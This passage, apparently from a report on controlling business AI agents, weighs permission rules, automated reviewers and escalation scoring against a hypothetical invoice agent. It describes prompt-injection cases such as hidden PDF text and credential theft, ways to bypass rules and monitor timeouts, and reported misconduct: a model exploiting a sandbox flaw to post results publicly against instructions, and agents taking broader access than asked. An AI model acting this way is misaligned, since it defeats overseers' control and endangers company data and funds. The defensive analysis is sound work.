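Next, the agent asks to release the €12,000. The ask rule matches, so a clerk gets an approval prompt. But the agent fills in the details of its own tool calls, and a confused or manipulated agent could enter €1,200 and stay under the limit. The payment tool should therefore refuse any call whose amount differs from the draft. AWS makes a similar distinction in a shop's discount rule, where the customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the order quantity.

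Suppose an attacker hides white text in a PDF saying that the supplier has a new bank account, and the agent asks to change the record. The deny rule blocks the request, however convincing the text is, so it never reaches a tired clerk who might approve it. AWS's gateway can also leave a forbidden tool off the list it gives the agent. When a supplier does change banks, an employee has to phone the supplier and update the record by hand.

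If a department handles 200 payments a day and clerks review only the 30 above €5,000, at two minutes each, their daily review time falls from six hours and 40 minutes to one hour. The other 170 payments, which could total up to €850,000 a day, go out without human review. Setting the limit is therefore a much bigger decision than approving a single payment.

The manufacturer couldn't write the whole table in AWS's rule language, which offers only "permit" and "forbid". AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a rule much like the payment limit that permits refunds under $500 for a user named John, but the company would have to build the approval step elsewhere, for example in the payment tool. AWS's announcement and technical article don't report how much such rules reduce prompts or incidents, so there is no figure for business software comparable to the 84%.

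### Approving a kind of agent once

Templates extend advance approval from single actions to whole agents. In Microsoft's version, an employee requests a ready-made agent, an administrator approves the request and assigns the policies, and the employee can then create the agent. Microsoft's *Create and Apply Governance Templates for Agent Publishing and Activation* describes the policies as a bundle covering audit logs, leaks of sensitive data and sharing with outsiders, among other things. Microsoft warns that without such bundles, one agent may get full access to the company's documents and no audit log, while another gets strict controls because a different administrator reviewed it.

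An administrator still approves each of these requests, so the main benefit is that nobody has to work out the policies again. Microsoft's exemption for its employees' lookup agents reduces the work further because it removes the individual review. For agents in the company-wide catalog, Microsoft also checks accessibility, responsible AI and the environment in which the employee built them.

The manufacturer could have used a template for Marta's complaints digest that, for example, let an agent read one team's complaints and post to one internal channel. The permission would expire after 90 days unless the owner renewed it. Marta could have started using her agent the same afternoon without an individual review. When she connected the contract files in April, the agent would have exceeded the template and gone to a reviewer. In September, an owner in sales would have had to renew it.

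A template that grants too much access passes the excess on to every agent built from it. It also does little to control how an agent uses its legitimate access. Microsoft notes that its Agent 365 "wraps agents with governance but doesn't control internal behavior".

### Upkeep and exceptions

In its account of auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. If a supplier moves its order portal to a new address, the invoice agent stops working until someone updates the list of approved servers. A person in a hurry may approve far more than the agent needs, because that is the quickest fix.

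Users who are tired of approval prompts grant similar exceptions. When a Claude Code user clicks "don't ask again" for a shell command, the software usually saves a rule that applies to all future sessions in that project. For a chain of commands, it can save up to five rules. A company can use central settings to make Claude Code ignore users' own permission rules, but its administrators must then handle requests for exceptions. Expiry dates would help here too, because somebody would have to request an old exception again.

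Rules also interact in ways that are easy to miss. In one AWS example, a shop has one rule that permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another that forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so together they block every gold refund. In another, adding a condition to the exception in a discount rule makes the rule look stricter but lets more orders through. AWS's software can find both problems by treating the rules as mathematical formulas, but it can't determine whether €5,000 is a sensible limit for the manufacturer.

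AWS wants to automate more of this work with Greenlight, a service in public preview that infers rules from a map of a company's data, according to TechRadar's *It's truly unlike anything else out there today* (2026). The article gives no test results, and a wrongly inferred rule could be as hard to notice as a badly written one.

Rules that match the text of a command are weaker still. Anthropic warns that a rule against `git push`, the command that sends code to a shared server, doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. A rule meant to restrict downloads to GitHub can fail when a link redirects elsewhere. Anthropic therefore doesn't regard such rules as a security boundary and recommends a sandbox when a restriction must hold.

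### Permitted actions that still do harm

The invoice agent may release payments of up to €5,000 without approval. If a hidden instruction makes it split a €12,000 payment into three of €4,000, all three go through. A daily limit for each supplier could prevent this, but rules written in AWS's rule language can't use stored information about earlier calls. The accounting system would have to keep the running total and either enforce the limit itself or supply the total for each check.

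Data can also leak through a permitted destination. Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its network filter allowed them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. It also concluded that approving a destination means approving everything a program can do there.

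Rules can miss mistakes that involve no attacker and no unusual combination of steps. Suppose a clerk tells the agent in the morning to hold all payments to a supplier because of a dispute. That afternoon, the agent overlooks the instruction and releases €3,000. The rules allow the payment because the amount is within the limit and the account is correct. A stricter limit would catch it, but would also send many payments the company wants to make to a person for review. A reviewer has to know what the clerk said to tell them apart, so some companies add a model that reads the user's instructions.

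### Whether limits should come before review

Anthropic argues for setting hard limits first and relying on the model's behavior second. Its best evidence is an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The agent did both in 24 of 25 runs.

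The 96% comes from repeated runs of a single prompt, so it is not a general failure rate. But the case shows why review can fail. The user gave the instruction, so checking whether the user had asked for the action would have found nothing wrong. An approval prompt would have gone to the same employee who had just trusted the email. Blocking unknown servers would have stopped the theft even if nobody recognized it.

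The usual objection to tight limits is that they remove much of an agent's value. AWS argues that fully scripted workflows turn an agent back into a traditional application. Anthropic acknowledges this tradeoff in its most isolated product, which runs code in a temporary container without access to the user's files. Mistakes in the container can do very little damage, but the agent can't do much useful work on those files. Anthropic's own practice has also moved toward more access. By May 2026, it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

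Limits can also make an agent more useful, because a company may let a confined agent work unattended. TechRadar's *We're building the foundation for the agentic era* (2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told customers that if they couldn't trust agents, they would use them only for "small, constrained tasks". In Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*, his colleague Marc Brooker describes the aim as people "on the loop", who define what agents may do. AWS sells these controls, but the argument doesn't depend on its products. The manufacturer, for example, would be reckless to let the invoice agent release payments overnight if the agent could also change bank details.

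How much a limit disrupts work depends on whether the agent was using the access. Blocking the invoice agent from changing bank details disrupts almost nothing, because those changes are rare and need a phone call anyway. If the agent could no longer email suppliers, a clerk would have to write to them about every missing box. The case for limits first is therefore strongest for access that an agent holds but doesn't use, which the company can look for in its logs. Three months of logs may be too few, since an agent that helps close the accounts in December will appear in October not to need the access for that work.

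## Automated reviewers: how they work and what they miss

An automated reviewer could compare the invoice agent's €3,000 payment with the clerk's earlier instruction to hold payments to that supplier, and block the payment. It could also read the whole run afterwards and raise an alarm. Anthropic's auto mode, a well-documented example, checks actions before they happen, and OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents checks runs after they finish.

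### How auto mode decides

Most of a coding agent's actions never reach the reviewing model. Anthropic describes three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, run at once. So do actions that the user has allowed through a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because developers can inspect and undo them through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code.
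3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The classifier starts with a fast filter, which answers yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter lets an action pass, the action runs. If not, the same model rereads the material and reasons through it before deciding. This second check is slower and costs more, but few actions need it.

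The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward a bad decision, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain a prompt injection. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside server. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for this. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the classifier missed more overeager actions. It missed the fewest when it received only tool calls, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

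The classifier doesn't see tool results, so if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. A separate program scans tool results for hidden instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads the results.

By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the user is working in, and it treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

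After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a single false alarm usually causes one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns the decision to the user, or ends the run if no user is available.

### The error rates from March

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases of overeager behaviour and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data:

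| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged.

The 17% corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, a sample so small that the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The selection of cases may also make the classifier look more accurate than it is. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect.

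Anthropic describes auto mode as a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip approval, but arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. In its later study, most of the 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command, which suggests that such careful reviewers may be rare.

### The base-rate problem at 100,000 actions a day

Suppose the hypothetical firm gets the same error rates, and one in 10,000 of its 100,000 daily actions is dangerous. The reviewer then catches about eight of the ten dangerous actions. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,990 harmless ones, or about 400. Only about 2% of its flags are real:

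share of flags that are real = dangerous actions caught ÷ (dangerous actions caught + harmless actions blocked)

The share depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common dangerous actions are in the first place:

| Dangerous actions | Caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 | 400 | 0.2% |

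Catching more dangerous actions would barely reduce the share of flags that are false alarms. A reviewer that caught all ten would still be wrong in nearly 98% of its flags. For half its flags to be correct, it could block only about one harmless action in 12,000. Each day, the fast filter alone would catch about one more dangerous action than the full classifier but raise about 8,100 more false alarms.

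A person reading every flag would find about 48 false alarms for every real one, and people tend to miss rare targets. Auto mode avoids most of this reading by returning blocked actions to the agent, but then nobody learns which eight blocks mattered unless someone reads the logs.

The firm might also see more than 400 false alarms. Its 100,000 actions all send or change something, but Anthropic doesn't make clear whether its own 10,000 calls include file reads and other actions that skip the classifier.

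By the same arithmetic, false alarms alone could explain the blocks reported at Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a blocked action and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. One Gusto engineer did find the blocks he encountered reasonable, which is some evidence that they weren't all false alarms.

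### What outsiders found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. It used tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorized. The test covered 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode's overall false-negative rate was 81.0%, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*.

Much of this comes from the second tier. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that 93 of the 253 actions took routes, such as direct file edits, that auto mode allowed without sending them to the classifier. Agents often edited files when the usual command-line tool was missing.

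The researchers chose tasks that invite misunderstandings, so the 81% doesn't mean that auto mode misses four in five dangerous actions in ordinary use. The result still weakens the case for exempting project files. A developer can undo a bad line of code before release, but a changed settings file may affect a running service before anyone looks at it. A company that copied this design for office work would have to decide what counts as "inside the project", and if it counted the whole accounting system, the reviewer would never check a payment.

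Anthropic also arranged two outside tests itself. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but both figures include the attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic, so the rate for unfamiliar attacks may be higher.

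For the other test, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result shows little about how well the reviewer works, because Anthropic's latest models gave in to only 0.09% of the attacks even with approval checks switched off.

The same test is more informative about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts (137 attacks) when Codex had full access, and in 5.83% (42 attacks) when it ran in Auto-review, its counterpart to auto mode. The reviewing step therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the figures may be out of date.

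Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved prompt injection for its coding agent, but wanted more independent confirmation. His caution seems fair. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its 17% figure, but it also chose which outside results to publish, and the one evaluation it had no part in is the least favorable.

### The rollout since August

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August, as Hall (2026) confirmed that day in *PSA*. A later release extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Where auto mode is unavailable, sessions start with manual approval. A project's settings file can't switch auto mode on, so a developer who downloads someone else's code doesn't inherit that person's choice to use it.

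On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again starting with individual and team plans. The company says its published data covers only Claude Code. Coding agents work mostly in files that someone can restore, so the error rates in that data may be a poor guide to an agent that writes to customers.

### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

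OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor, then built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the full trajectory, including everything the agent read and the reasoning it wrote before acting. The more serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes.

Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. That is roughly seven a day, or fewer than one in 10,000 trajectories, so a small team could read them all carefully. The low number doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed. OpenAI's evidence was that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported on their own, plus others they hadn't. This is a fairly weak test, because employees report only what they notice.

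The monitor also depends on reasoning that reveals what the agent is doing. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. OpenAI has acknowledged accidentally grading the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear loss of useful information but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described problems with a model that can work on its own for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the instructions of the public project it was working on called for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same point.

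OpenAI concluded that checking single actions was no longer enough, because each step of a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. A persistent model can also learn to exploit gaps in an approval system. OpenAI's models also got worse at retaining instructions as runs grew longer. The invoice agent made the same kind of mistake when it overlooked the hold on payments.

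OpenAI paused internal use of the model, trained it to remember instructions better and built a new monitor. The monitor follows the trajectory as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It gives no numbers but reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

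One of those low-severity misses was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no harm because it timed out before it ran. OpenAI appears to have rated the miss by its actual outcome, but a company deciding whether to trust a monitor should care more about what would have happened if the command had run.

OpenAI's monitoring was still incomplete after its agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation in July. In August, the company paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company used the time partly to expand the coverage of its monitoring systems.

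### Delay, context and what can still be stopped

| | Auto mode | OpenAI's March monitor | OpenAI's monitor for long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it checks | Before an action runs | After the agent has acted | While the run continues |
| What it reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The full trajectory, with reasoning | The trajectory so far |
| What the agent waits for | The classifier's decision on riskier actions | Nothing | The user, if the monitor pauses the session |
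| What it can still stop | That action | Repetition and further damage | The rest of the run |

For the invoice agent, a 30-minute delay would be acceptable for payment drafts but not for emails. An earlier check has to be quick, but reading a long trajectory carefully takes time. *The Agent Knew* (2026) measured a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before each action. The monitor took 33 seconds per call and used 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn.

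At that speed, an agent that takes 50 actions a day would spend nearly half an hour waiting. This might be fine overnight, but not while a customer is on the phone. Reviewing all 100,000 of the firm's actions would take more than 900 hours a day. Auto mode's fast filter reduces this problem because only the actions it flags need the slow check.

*The Agent Knew* also tested a faster method, which reads signals inside the agent's own model and takes less than a tenth of a second. It requires access to the model's internals, which a company usually doesn't have when it rents a model from a provider.

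More context can help a reviewer, despite Anthropic's results. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a reviewer that receives the task, the earlier tool outputs and a report of what a command did when the system ran it. The system keeps the results only if the reviewer approves. This should help with a command such as `python3 setup.py`, whose text shows very little about what it will do. The reviewer is told to treat all this material as evidence and never as orders, which is meant to limit prompt injection. But the method works only where the system can discard the effects of a trial run, which it can't do with an email sent to a supplier.

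Hossain and colleagues found that their monitor relied heavily on a comparison with the user's own restrictions. With the comparison, it caught 69 of 80 violations (86%) and raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases (4%). When they removed it, the monitor caught only 37.5% of violations and its false alarm rate rose to 12.5%. When the full monitor could block actions, unauthorized actions by one of the two test agents fell from 52 in 120 malicious runs to six, and the agent completed 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104. Both agents used small open models, so the figures may not apply to the products companies buy.

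### What happens when the check times out

Microsoft lets customers connect an outside reviewer to agents they build in Copilot Studio. The reviewer can be Microsoft's own Defender, another company's product or something the customer wrote. Before each tool call, Copilot Studio sends the reviewer the user's message, recent chat, earlier tool outputs, the proposed call and the agent's reason for it.

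In an example from Microsoft's guide for developers, a user asks an agent to email a customer. The agent looks up the right address but also puts an outsider's address in the blind-copy field. The reviewer detects the extra address and blocks the email. Unlike auto mode, Copilot Studio then stops the agent and notifies the user of the block.

If the reviewer doesn't reply within one second, the tool runs by default, according to both Microsoft's announcement of the feature and its developer guide. Microsoft's administrator guide adds a setting for late replies and errors, which is "Allow the agent to respond" unless an administrator changes it to "Block the query". The same guide later states without exception that the tool runs after one second, but the simplest reading is that this describes the default. A customer that needs the tool blocked when a reply is late should test the setting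 with a deliberately slow reviewer, especially since the February 2026 version of the guide still described a preview.

Allowing an action when the reviewer times out may be reasonable for an agent that looks up holiday policies, since a broken reviewer would otherwise stop the service, but it's a poor default for an agent that releases payments. If one in a thousand of the firm's daily tool calls timed out, 100 actions a day would run unchecked. Timeouts would probably cluster when many agents start at once. A reviewer that needed 33 seconds, like the one in *The Agent Knew*, would never block anything under the default setting, because its answer would come too late.

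Other failures are easy to overlook because the agents keep working. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* explains that without a certain connector, Defender still blocks suspicious actions but shows no alerts in its portal. By contrast, from 1 July 2026, existing Agent 365 rules that customers had set to block stopped blocking until customers defined them again in a new menu. Microsoft announced this change in advance and exempted Copilot Studio checks that run through an older Defender product. Yet it listed real-time protection for Copilot Studio among the features that now need an Agent 365 licence, so customers without one should check whether their agents still have any protection.

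### Shared blind spots and misread consent

Auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, so one Claude model was reviewing the work of another. Models from one company share much of their training and may misunderstand the same instruction in the same way. The 17% miss rate includes some of these shared mistakes, because the 52 cases were real actions by Claude, but it can't include mistakes that nobody noticed.

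A second reviewer helps only if it catches dangerous actions that the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions and their misses are unrelated, only about 3% get past both. If they miss the same actions, 17% still get through, and the company has paid for a second reviewer that catches nothing new. OpenAI runs several monitors over its trajectories, including older models, but they all come from OpenAI. A model from another company seems more likely to make different mistakes, and Copilot Studio's outside check lets a company use one. The company would still have to measure how much the two reviewers' misses overlap.

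Mistakes about user consent may be harder to fix. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

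Anthropic has since designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to run the command herself or leave auto mode. This works for actions that are almost never legitimate, but a company can't apply the same rule to supplier payments.

More precise approvals would help with payments. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an approval works only once and covers one exact file, so it no longer counts if the agent changes the file afterwards. The designers added both conditions only after their measurements showed they were needed. If the manufacturer treated payment drafts this way, a clerk's approval of €12,000 for 400 boxes could not also cover €13,200 for 440, or next month's invoice from the same supplier.

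## Which actions are sent to a person

A clerk who checks one exact payment draft at a time does not have time to read every search and email as well, so the manufacturer has to choose which of the invoice agent's actions to escalate. Escalating whatever looks suspicious could miss an ordinary-looking email that may commit the company to paying, and could take up the clerk's time with an odd-looking draft that is easy to delete.

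### What makes an action worth a person's time

Products and official guidance keep returning to much the same criteria. For the invoice agent they look like this:

| Criterion | Lower priority | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Draft a payment | Release it to the bank |
| Blast radius | Correct one invoice | Change a record that every later payment relies on |
| Sensitivity of data | Read a delivery date | Read suppliers' bank details |
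| Whether anything leaves the company | Post a note to the accounts team | Email a supplier |
| Privilege used | Search the orders | Delete logs or change permissions |
| Novelty | Write to a weekly contact | Write to an address it has never used |
| Automated reviewer's uncertainty | The request clearly matches the clerk's instructions | The reviewer can't tell whether the clerk asked for it |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates factors that make harm worse from factors that make it more likely. Access to outside systems appears in both groups, because an agent that sends data out can leak it and an agent that reads outside content is exposed to prompt injection.

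Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. IMDA points out that a change is hard to undo once it has triggered an obligation, such as a contract. If the agent emails a supplier that the manufacturer will pay for all 440 boxes, a second email can withdraw the promise, but the supplier may hold the manufacturer to the first. Reading a price list doesn't change the database, but if the agent shares the list with an outsider, the disclosure can't be undone.

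Actions that leave the company deserve extra attention partly because the company can no longer fix mistakes itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, argues that an organisation can govern all of its own agents by itself, but that its controls weaken as those agents deal with other organisations' agents. If the supplier also uses an agent to read its mail, that agent might act on the invoice agent's mistake within seconds, and the manufacturer cannot stop it.

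The privilege criterion covers some actions that look like routine maintenance. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Deleting the logs destroys evidence that a later review would need, so the Directorate wants such requests quarantined until a person approves them.

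Software can easily measure novelty. IMDA's example is a delivery agent that picks a route twice as long as the median. But everything a new agent does is novel, and so is an established agent's first year-end closing. Novelty is therefore most informative for an agent with a long history of routine work.

Sending uncertain cases to a person helps only if the automated reviewer tends to be unsure when it is wrong. Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misread consent, and a company that escalated only uncertain cases would miss any such errors the reviewer made with high confidence. Disagreement between two reviewers may reveal some of them.

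### Agents first, then their actions

Scoring every action on seven criteria would be a lot of work, so a company can start by ranking its agents. If the hypothetical firm picks out the 100 of its 2,000 agents that could do the most harm, and they act as often as the rest, it has 5,000 actions a day to review. Its three reviewers can check about one in seven of those, so the firm still has to rank the actions.

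Microsoft ranks agents at a much larger scale. Redmond Channel Partner reports that the company considers manual review of all its agents impractical and prioritizes them by permissions, connectors and usage patterns. Microsoft's registry already supplies much of the information needed. For agents built on uploaded files, its inventory also shows each file's sensitivity label.

A related assessment decides how an agent gets published. According to Powers and colleagues, Microsoft's IT department looks at the agent's data, compliance, security, identity, responsible AI issues and actions. The questions about actions cover whether the agent only reads or also writes, whether it acts outside Microsoft's own environment, and how autonomous it is. The agent then falls into one of four tiers:

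- Green agents get automatic approval.
- Yellow agents can go live while the review is still under way.
- Amber agents have to wait for review and approval.
- Red agents need a special exception for high risk.

The yellow tier is a compromise that allows a few days of exposure so that builders don't have to wait. That seems sensible for an agent whose mistakes can be undone, but less so for one that writes to customers. Powers and colleagues don't explain how the answers combine into a colour.

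Microsoft's *Governing AI agents at scale* (2026) adds reach to the criteria, meaning whether an agent serves one person, a team or the whole company. It treats agents that only read and present data as low risk, because their access is tied to their creators' access. Such an agent is low risk only if its creator's access is modest. For example, Marta's complaints digest could read every negotiated price in the company because Marta had access to them.

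Usage is the hardest of Microsoft's criteria to apply. Cowork, one of its newest agents, became its most widely used within weeks and had 58,000 active users. Redmond Channel Partner notes that such rapid adoption may indicate either value or emerging risk. An agent that nobody uses can also be dangerous if it has access to payroll, yet a company that multiplied access by usage would give it a score of zero. Ranking agents by access first, then by usage when their access is similar, would be safer.

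Ranking agents separately can also understate the risk of those that other agents rely on. In the fraud involving three agents, the one that updated suppliers' contact details would have ranked low because it never handled money. IMDA's list of risk factors includes the number and importance of the business processes an agent supports, which would raise this agent's ranking.

### A score for the invoice agent

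The criteria don't settle what to do when they conflict, as when an action is rare but irreversible. Expected loss combines them:

expected loss = probability of harm × size of loss

Novelty and the automated reviewer's uncertainty mostly affect the probability. Reversibility, blast radius and the sensitivity of the data mostly affect the size of the loss. But a large expected loss is no reason to involve a person who can't reduce it, so the score needs another factor:

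value of a review = expected loss × share of it that the reviewer would prevent

That share depends on whether she would notice the problem and whether she could still do anything about it. Suppose the manufacturer wants its agent to set up new suppliers as well, and also to send invoice data to the company's outside auditor. It might rank six actions as follows, with invented numbers throughout:

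| Action | How often | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Expected loss | Share prevented | Value of one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a new supplier and its bank account | 2 a week | 1 in 500 | €60,000 | €120 | 80% | €96 |
| Send a month's invoice data to the auditor | 1 a month | 1 in 200 | €10,000 | €50 | 70% | €35 |
| Release a payment above €5,000 | 30 a day | 1 in 1,000 | €12,000 | €12 | 50% | €6 |
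| Email a supplier about missing goods | 20 a day | 1 in 200 | €1,200 | €6 | 75% | €4.50 |
| Draft a payment that the automated reviewer has flagged as odd | 10 a day | 1 in 10 | €40 | €4 | 50% | €2 |
| Release a payment of €5,000 or less | 170 a day | 1 in 1,000 | €2,000 | €2 | 50% | €1 |

Reviewing a new supplier prevents 48 times as much loss on average as reviewing a flagged draft, even though the draft is 50 times as likely to be harmful. A wrong draft costs €40 in staff time to correct, whereas a false supplier could collect several payments before anyone noticed. Over a week, checking the two new suppliers would prevent about €192 of losses on average, compared with about €100 for checking all 50 flagged drafts.

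The 80% in the first row assumes the reviewer phones the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice. If she only looked at the agent's summary, the share and the value of her review might both be close to zero.

The ranking also depends on how long each review takes. If the phone call about the new supplier takes 15 minutes, that review prevents €6.40 of losses per minute. Reviewing the file for the auditor takes five minutes and prevents €7 per minute, so it moves into first place. Reviewing all 170 small payments would prevent about €170 of losses a day, nearly as much as reviewing the 30 large ones (€180), but it would take five hours and 40 minutes instead of one hour.

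Nobody knows the probability that a new supplier is false, especially at a company that has never had a false one. But the ranking doesn't depend on a precise estimate. If the chance were 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 500, reviewing a new supplier would still be worth €9.60, more than reviewing a large payment. The numbers would have to be wrong by a factor of about 16 to change the order.

A more serious weakness is that the score can rate a rare disaster the same as a smaller, likelier loss. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing €10 million has the same expected loss as a 1 in 10 chance of losing €10,000, but only the first could bankrupt the manufacturer. A company can deal with this by escalating every action that could lose more than a set amount, however unlikely the loss. The score also counts only the company's own losses unless somebody adds the harm to other people, such as an employee whose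 medical records leak.

Where a reviewer would prevent almost nothing, as in the Drift theft, the company should spend its money elsewhere, however large the expected loss.

Dayos, a business software company, used a simpler method for the agent that handles its internal IT requests. According to a case study that IMDA published, Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The last question resembles the share a reviewer could prevent. Dayos didn't score the probability of a mistake, so it didn't have to guess that number.

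The scores produced three tiers. The agent resolves 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new software releases.

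The lowest tier looks too permissive. Dayos calls every action in it fully reversible, but if the agent gives the wrong person access, revoking it later doesn't recover whatever that person copied. The employee who made the request confirms the agent's proposal, which is no protection if the requester is an attacker posing as an employee. Attackers have often got into companies by persuading a help desk to reset a password. The case study gives no error rates for any tier.

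### How products divide the work

Most products that let agents act have tiers of this kind, though they draw the lines in different places.

| Product | Runs without approval | Waits for a person | Leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, at launch | Most browsing and research | Purchases; sending email under supervision | Bank transfers |
| Amazon's Bedrock Agents | Calls with no confirmation setting | Calls set to confirmation or return of control | Anything without a tool |
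| Microsoft's Payables Agent | Reading invoices, preparing drafts | Posting an invoice | Releasing a new supplier's record |
| Tencent's CodeBuddy | Reading files | Edits, shell commands, network requests | Tools under a deny rule |

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it described three levels of protection. The agent asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, such as a purchase. For some sensitive tasks, such as sending email, it uses a "watch mode" that pauses the agent if the user leaves the page. It refuses other tasks outright, such as bank transfers. A consumer can make the transfer herself with little trouble, but an accounts department would have much less reason to use an agent that refused to do it.

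Watch mode makes sense when the danger doesn't come from any single click, but it requires constant attention, which people are bad at giving. It also requires one person per agent, so a company couldn't use it for 2,000 agents or for an invoice agent that works at night.

Amazon leaves the choice to the developer. With user confirmation, a Bedrock agent shows the user the proposed call, and the user approves or rejects it. With return of control, the agent passes the details of the call to the company's own software instead of carrying it out. That software can show the details to someone, let her correct the amount, and then make the call. Return of control takes more work to build, but it suits the manufacturer better because the request can go to a clerk in accounts instead of whoever is talking to the agent.

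CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, can read files freely but needs approval for anything riskier. According to IMDA, approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval for a shell command is permanent for that project or command. This is odd, because a shell command can do far more damage. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring for suspicious commands, which need new approval even if the user has already allowed that kind of command.

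The products also differ in what makes the agent stop and ask for confirmation. OpenAI trained its model to recognize when it needs confirmation, so the model may fail to ask if it misjudges the situation or is manipulated. In Amazon's service, the developer's setting triggers the request regardless of the model's judgment. IMDA prefers enforcement by the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. Training is a poor replacement for fixed settings but a useful addition to them, because a trained model can detect risks that the developer never listed.

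### What official guidance asks for

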